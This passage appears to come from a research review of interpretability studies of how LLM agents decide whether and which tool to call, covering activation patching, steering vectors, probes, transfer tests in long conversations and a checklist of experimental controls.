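Activation patching can be used to study ordinary runs without averaged vectors. Wu and colleagues took pairs of equally long prompts that call for different tools and computed the difference between their hidden states at the last prompt token. They then added either the whole difference or only the part along the steering direction to the hidden state in one of the runs. They had built the steering direction from other requests.

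Copying the whole difference had a clear effect at 29 layers across five models. At those layers, copying only the steering part achieved 30% to 84% of that effect. Much of this comes from the steering part's size, since it made up 46% to 86% of the difference's length. Per unit of length, it was still more effective than the remainder at all 29 layers, though by less than 10% at two of them. The steering direction therefore captures much of the difference between the two requests, but the remainder also contributes to the effect.

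The effects of patching one component at a time differed between models. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the output of the strongest attention head changed the score of the original tool's first token by 6.5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the strongest MLP block. Two heads in layer 17, halfway through the network, had the largest effects. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest head and the strongest MLP block each changed the score by only about 0.4, so the choice in that model is probably spread over many components.

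Patching at different token positions suggests that attention carries the choice from the words of the request to the end of the prompt. In the first layer, only patches at the words of the request had any effect. About two thirds of the way through the layers, replacing a whole layer's attention output at the last prompt token closed 44% of the gap between the two tools' scores in Gemma 3 4B and 41% in Qwen3-4B. Replacing the MLP output at the same place closed 2% to 3%.

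That is close to the depth at which steering begins to work. In the sampled layers up to layer 16 in Gemma and layer 21 in Qwen, steering switched fewer than ten of the 210 pairs. This suggests that attention brings the relevant information from the request and the tool list to the last position at about this depth, and that steering earlier has little information to act on. For the decision whether to call a tool at all, Gong and colleagues found that MLP blocks contributed most in Qwen3-8B, so the two decisions may depend on partly different components. This comparison is loose because the studies measured different quantities in different models.

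### Attention to the right tool

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured how much attention the last prompt token directs at each tool's definition. (This is not the Yuqi Chen who led the two steering studies.) Three models made 198 wrong choices in 900 BFCL trials. In 80% of these, the right tool's definition received the most attention, compared with 21% expected by chance. Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but fail at the step of choosing it.

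The repairs seem to support that. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed 18% of the errors, and listing it twice fixed 17%. Raising the attention to its definition fixed 91%, as did adding a steering vector toward it. Of the errors that at least one of these last two interventions fixed, both fixed 87%. This overlap is weak evidence for Chen's conclusion that they act on the same bottleneck, because two unrelated interventions that each fix 91% of errors would overlap by about 83% anyway. Both also required the researcher to specify the right tool.

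Many of the errors may come from the test format. When Chen had the models choose by scoring each candidate name in a fixed template, they were right in 78% of trials. When they wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool in 93%. If both tests used the same trials, at least two thirds of the 198 errors disappeared when the models wrote freely. It is therefore unclear how often a model in normal use attends to the right tool but calls another.

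In a separate test on invented tools, raising attention only in the last quarter of the layers increased correct choices from 82% to 99%, while raising it in the first half reduced accuracy. The last quarter comes after the layers where Wu and colleagues' steering direction had its largest lead over the output direction. Raising attention there may therefore help the model copy the tool's name from the list more than it helps the model compare tools. When Chen raised attention only to the description, not the name, the model corrected 44% of its errors but got 39% of its previously correct choices wrong.

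### What capabilities a request requires

A request can require certain capabilities regardless of which tools are listed. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo and colleagues omit tool lists and study what information hidden states contain about the request itself. They classify each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing, and whether it changes something in the world, which gives eight classes. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs only outside information, while a request to pay the highest of this month's utility bills has all three properties. The labels follow the literal verbs, so "find a hotel" does not count as an action even if the user probably means to book one.

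The researchers wrote half of their 1,600 training requests in sets of eight, with one request per class about the same scenario, to keep the probes from learning to associate subjects with classes. They also tested the probes on domains and benchmarks absent from the training data. The probes' lead over text classifiers is therefore unlikely to come from subject matter alone.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes detected processing best at layer 7, outside information at layer 14, and changes in the world at layer 16. Wu and colleagues' steering first switched a substantial number of calls at about layer 16 in the same model. This order would fit a model that works out what a request requires and then matches that to a tool. However, the two studies used different prompts and positions, and the layer where a probe works best need not be the first one that holds the information.

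Misleading wording affected some probes more than others. On requests written to suggest the wrong answer about one property, Llama's probe for changes in the world was still right 97% of the time, while the probes for outside information and processing fell to 73% and 67%. A request to book or delete something may be easier to recognise from its meaning than a request that needs fresh data.

The "silent" in the title refers to the gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' own answers. Choo and colleagues explained the three properties to each model, gave four labelled examples and asked it to classify the same requests. The models' answers were right on all three properties for 54% to 69% of requests, compared with 92% to 95% for the probes. In Llama, the gap was wide for outside information (79% for the model's answers, 97% for the probes) and almost absent for changes in the world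 (98% and 99%).

It is doubtful that the models hold an answer they fail to output. The probes learned the labelling rules from 1,600 examples, while the models were given four. The text classifiers were trained on 1,600 examples too, but had no access to the models' hidden states. For Llama, the best text classifier scored 18 points above the model's own answers, and the probe scored 26 points above them. Training on the labels could therefore explain most of the gap. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to fine-tune the models to output the labels.

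Choo and colleagues did not test whether models use this information when they pick a tool. Researchers could test this with steering. They could give a model a flight-search tool and a flight-booking tool, then push its state on a search request along the direction for changes in the world. They would do this at a middle layer, with the output-aligned part of the direction removed. If the model then called the booking tool, the property would have a causal role in the choice. If the call stayed the same, the probe might be reading a feature of the request that doesn't affect the choice.

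## How well the results hold on new tasks and in multi-step work

Most of the probes and steering vectors described so far were tested on requests similar to those used to build them, with the same tools and instructions and usually only one call to make. An agent in real use gets new requests, and it makes each decision with a growing record of earlier calls and results in its context. Several studies test what happens when the task, the wording or the number of steps changes.

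### New tasks and new wording

The necessity probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* predicts whether a model will fail a task without tools. To test it on new tasks, Chung-En Sun and colleagues trained it on three of the five single-step environments in each category, then used it to guide the model on all five. In all six models, the trade-off between accuracy and number of calls stayed close to the ordinary probe's.

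This is a mild test, because three fifths of the test tasks came from environments the probe was trained on. A loss of ten points on the two new environments would lower the average by only four points. The new environments also shared a category with the old ones, so a probe that had learned to detect long numbers in calculator problems could use the same cue in problems about prime numbers.

Sun and colleagues also applied the probe, without retraining, to Qwen3-4B on six sets of factual questions from Search-o1, a framework for search agents. Its AUROC dropped from 0.95 on their own benchmark to between 0.68 and 0.80. New probes trained on each question set did only slightly better, averaging 0.77 against 0.74 for the original probe. The signal therefore seems weaker on factual questions in general, as in the TruthfulQA results, and moving the probe to a new benchmark explains only a small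 part of the drop.

The claim of up to 56% fewer searches without a loss of accuracy is based on the retrained probes. The table compares those probes with the default prompt and with a prompt describing tool use as mandatory. Each test set has 250 questions, except Bamboogle, which has 63.

| Question set | AUROC: transferred, retrained | Default: searches, accuracy | "Mandatory" prompt: searches, accuracy | Probe&Prefill: searches, accuracy |
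|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.73, 0.75 | 263, 44.8% | 252, 44.8% | 248, 42.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79, 0.84 | 344, 69.6% | 289, 68.8% | 275, 69.2% |
| HotpotQA | 0.74, 0.80 | 802, 26.0% | 367, 26.0% | 404, 28.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.80, 0.80 | 670, 36.4% | 312, 36.0% | 297, 39.2% |
| Bamboogle | 0.68, 0.80 | 188, 25.4% | 78, 30.2% | 87, 34.9% |
| MuSiQue | 0.70, 0.64 | 829, 19.6% | 362, 20.4% | 431, 20.4% |

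The "mandatory" prompt saved about as many searches as the probe, and on three of the sets it saved more. Under the default prompt, the model searched more than three times per HotpotQA question. Most of the saving probably came from cutting these repeated searches, not from recognizing questions that need no search. The probe's lead in accuracy on HotpotQA is seven questions, and the researchers picked the best of five thresholds using the same test questions.

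The probe looks more useful when searches are scarce. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it reached 33.6% accuracy with 175 searches, while a prompt forbidding tools reached 28.8% with 159.

Gong and colleagues ran similar tests with their tool-call vector, which they built from coding prompts that differ in one verb. They applied it to web search, SQL queries and email, with 100 pairs of requests for each. They kept the vector's direction but rescaled it for each domain, which requires some labelled examples from that domain. On Qwen3-8B, adding the vector produced a call in every case, and subtracting it prevented every call. A random vector of the same length changed nothing. On Granite-3.3-8B, the average success rate was only 43.0%.

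The new pairs still differed in one leading word and used the original prompt layout. To remove the leading-word cue, Gong and colleagues wrote 600 requests with no action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that", and kept a sample of those that led to a call. Subtracting the original vector, without rescaling, suppressed 93.1% of Qwen3-8B's calls and 35.5% of Granite's.

This test covers only suppression, which disturbing the model can also cause. Gong and colleagues report results for random vectors only at 1.5 times the original length. At that length, a random vector suppressed 16.2% of calls in Qwen3-8B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. The high rate in Qwen3.5-9B makes the real vector's 100% suppression there weaker evidence.

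### Inside long conversations

The hardest test of the tool-call vector used recorded customer service conversations from τ²-Bench. For Qwen3-8B, these were telecom conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 available tools. Gong and colleagues added or subtracted the vector at the model's next decision, without rescaling it. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have answered in text. A random vector changed 1.5% and 0% of these decisions, respectively.

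The table gives the results for all seven models, with random vectors in brackets where they changed anything.

| Model | New domains | No action verb: calls suppressed | Conversations: calls suppressed | Conversations: calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 100% | 61.3% (0.5%) | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 93.1% | 36.7% (1.5%) | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 97.0% (8.0%) | 73.0% |
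| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1% | 100% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 91.3% (17.3%) | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 100% | 75.0% (0.5%) | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0% | 35.5% | 95.5% (2.0%) | 45.0% |

How well a vector works on one kind of new data does not predict how well it works on another. Qwen3-8B's vector worked perfectly in the new domains but suppressed the fewest calls in conversations. Granite's vector did worst on short requests but suppressed nearly every call in conversations.

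Two of the vectors also faced an easier transfer test. Gong and colleagues built the Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral vectors from τ²-Bench telecom conversations rather than coding prompts. Mistral's was then tested on retail conversations and Qwen3.5-4B's on telecom again. Even so, Qwen3.5-4B's vector induced calls at only 7.5% of the text decisions, the lowest rate of the seven.

The size of the effect also depends on the context. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the tool-call token's logit by 7.39 on coding prompts and by 19.42 in conversations. Subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48 and 5.55, respectively. A vector that acted only through its overlap with the token's output weights would shift the logit by a similar amount in every context, apart from differences in the final rescaling, so the later layers seem to respond to the vector differently depending on the context.

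These figures concern the first token of one reply, so they do not show whether an induced call was useful or how applying the vector throughout a conversation would affect it. When Chen and colleagues applied their heading vectors at every step of a task, the vectors lowered accuracy.

### Tasks with several steps

Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes 450 test tasks that chain three computations, lookups or pieces of code, each using the previous result. Probes trained on 180 other tasks of this kind predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. Guided by its probe, Qwen3-4B made 437 tool calls instead of 1,719, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%.

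Here too, a plain instruction did nearly as well. With a prompt describing tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made only 83 calls and solved 83.6% of the tasks. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem of calling tools too rarely. The probe raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 80.3% by nearly doubling its calls, while a prompt that made tool use mandatory raised accuracy to 77.8% with far fewer extra calls.

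Results from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, suggest that the inserted opening sentence, "I can solve this directly", has an effect apart from the probe. With the probe at its highest threshold, the model made 85 calls and solved 59.2% of the tasks. Under a prompt that forbade tools, it made a similar number of calls (108) but solved only 26.7%. Starting the model's answer with that sentence evidently leads to quite different attempts than telling it to answer directly.

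In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater trained their probes on longer records from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. The probes use sparse features averaged over the last 32 tokens before each step to predict whether the dataset's reference solution calls a tool next, not whether the model will. On new records, the probes for Gemma 3 27B were right for 71.4% of steps, slightly below the 75% mentioned earlier for GPT-OSS-20B. Probes on the plain hidden states did better, but Tatsat and Shater preferred sparse features because a person can inspect them.

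When GPT-OSS acted on held-out records itself, it missed 34.2% of the required calls. The probe had flagged about three quarters of these, but it detects about the same share (74%) of all steps that require a tool. As with the knowing-doing gap, this result therefore does not show that the model recognized the need for a tool. The probe may be responding to how a step looks, since four of its five strongest features respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

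The probe would also produce many false alarms if used as a warning system. It wrongly flags 23% of steps that need no tool. If that rate also holds for steps where the model makes no call, only about 55% of warnings about a missing call would be correct.

Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes to multi-step BFCL tasks without retraining. The predictions matched the benchmark's labels on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. However, the published error rates for the two models imply that about 88% of these steps require a tool. Always predicting "tool needed" would therefore be about as accurate as GPT-OSS's probe and about ten points more accurate than Gemma's, so the agreement rates alone don't show that the probes transferred.

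A second probe, which predicts the risk of the next action, has a similar weakness. It assigned the right risk level on 90.3% of GPT-OSS's Nemotron tool steps, but always guessing "low risk" would have been right on 88.8%. The probe was more informative about dangerous actions, detecting 49 of 69, although the risk labels come from keywords, such as those for passwords and outgoing messages.

### Acting on a readout

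Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it follows a readout of the right tool instead of its own output. On conversations from τ-bench's airline environment, a probe predicted the upcoming tool better than control probes trained on shuffled labels or noise. But replacing the model's call with the tool picked by their readout changed task success by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, or between six fewer successes and one more on twenty tasks.

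The poor result is easy to explain if the readout chooses less accurately than the model, as it did on BFCL (74% against 92% for Gemma 3 4B), because errors accumulate over several steps. If a task needed five independent choices at these rates, the model would get all five right 66% of the time and the readout 22%.

A probe that beats shuffled labels may also be using simple regularities in the conversation, such as the fact that an agent usually looks up a customer before changing a booking. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, check for such regularities in a related task: determining from hidden states which earlier call supplied information to a later one. For example, if one call returns a user's ID and a later call uses that ID to fetch an order, the second depends on the first.

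Qwen3-32B's runs on τ-bench's retail tasks yielded 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of which had a dependency between the calls. A probe given the hidden states at the end of both calls detected these dependencies with an AUROC of 0.869. Using only the calls' positions in the conversation gave 0.792, and adding tool names and overlapping text raised this to 0.830. The hidden states therefore improve AUROC by only about 0.04 over these cues.

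To see what the probe responds to, Sun and Kazakov altered one tool result midway through each conversation and let the agent continue. Replacing an ID with another valid ID hardly changed the decoded dependencies (a shift of 0.06 standard deviations), while emptying the result changed them strongly (0.87). Part of this difference arises because an empty result forces the agent to change its plan. On a second benchmark, they kept the later calls fixed and still found shifts of 0.02 for the replaced ID and 0.70 for the emptied result. The probe seems to track how calls are connected more than the specific values passed between them.

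Copying in activations from another conversation changed the output of a probe later in the network but not the call the model made. The model may carry the information forward without using it for that decision, or other parts of its state may have compensated for the change.

Newly trained probes also had an advantage over position on three other benchmarks where agents act step by step. They had no advantage when the model planned all its calls at once, because the order of the calls then largely revealed the dependencies.

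### Flagging a wrong choice

Tool vectors can also indicate how clear a choice is. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the weather request had similarities of 0.99 to the weather tool and 0.71 to the search tool, a gap of 0.28. A state of (2.1, 1.9) would still be closer to the weather tool, but the gap would be less than 0.05. Wu and colleagues tested whether requests with small gaps lead to wrong calls more often. They compared the gap with the difference in probability between the two best candidates, calculated from either the first token of each tool's name or the whole name.

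| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC: tool-vector gap | AUROC: first token | AUROC: full name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap clearly beat the first-token comparison on three models. It did about as well as the full-name comparison, given the uncertainty, and was much faster. Computing the gap takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, while scoring every full name takes more than twice as long as processing the prompt.

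The estimates are rough because there are so few errors, and the 95% interval for Gemma 3 12B runs from 0.64 to 0.90. Even with an AUROC of 0.78, finding the rare errors would mean checking many correct calls. About 100 of Llama's 453 correct calls would look riskier than a typical wrong one. A small gap may also mean only that the request is ambiguous, which a person could often tell from its text.

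Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, 2026) instead train probes on the hidden state at the end of a finished call, as Kait Healy and colleagues did before them. These probes need labelled errors and come too late to guide the model as it writes the call, but they can also detect wrong arguments, which the tool-vector gap cannot.

### A checklist of controls

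Many of the doubts in this section arise because a simpler method might have given the same result. Seven controls would address most of them:

- for readouts, a text-only baseline and the first-token score
- for steering, a random direction of the same length and an output direction
- for both, held-out requests, new tools or tasks, and a layer chosen on separate data, so that researchers do not report the luckiest of many layers

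A readout should also beat the rule of always giving the most common answer, as the BFCL result for Tatsat and Shater's probes illustrates.

The table shows which controls five of the main studies ran. A dash means that the control does not apply to the study's method.

| Control | *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* | Gong and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *Beyond the Black Box* | Sun and Kazakov |
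|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| First-token score | Yes, on one model | Used as the outcome | Yes, for flagging errors | No | – |
| Random direction | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Output direction | – | No | Yes, on three models | – | – |
| Held-out requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New tools or tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with changed tool lists | Yes | Yes, with new probes |
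| Layer chosen on separate data | Uses all layers | Partly | Partly | Uses a fixed set | Uses a fixed set |

The "partly" for Wu and colleagues refers to their choice of middle layers, described earlier. Gong and colleagues found their layer using the same held-out pairs on which they first measured the vector, but they kept that layer for all the transfer tests.

The missing controls matter most for claims about the model's knowledge or decision. They matter less if the goal is only a warning that takes little compute, since a warning can be useful whatever it detects.

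### Larger and closed models

The studies in this section all tested open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Yeats and colleagues, who studied 18 such models, caution that their findings may not hold for closed ones. Testing closed models would largely be up to their developers.

Results from open models give mixed evidence about what to expect at larger sizes. Yeats and colleagues' error probes had an AUROC about 0.06 higher on models with 70 billion parameters than on models with about 8 billion. In the Qwen3 models, the necessity probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* improved with size only up to 14 billion parameters. The effects of steering showed no steady trend with size. In conversations, the tool-call vector suppressed more calls in Qwen3-14B than in the two smaller Qwen3 models but induced fewer than it did in Qwen3-4B.
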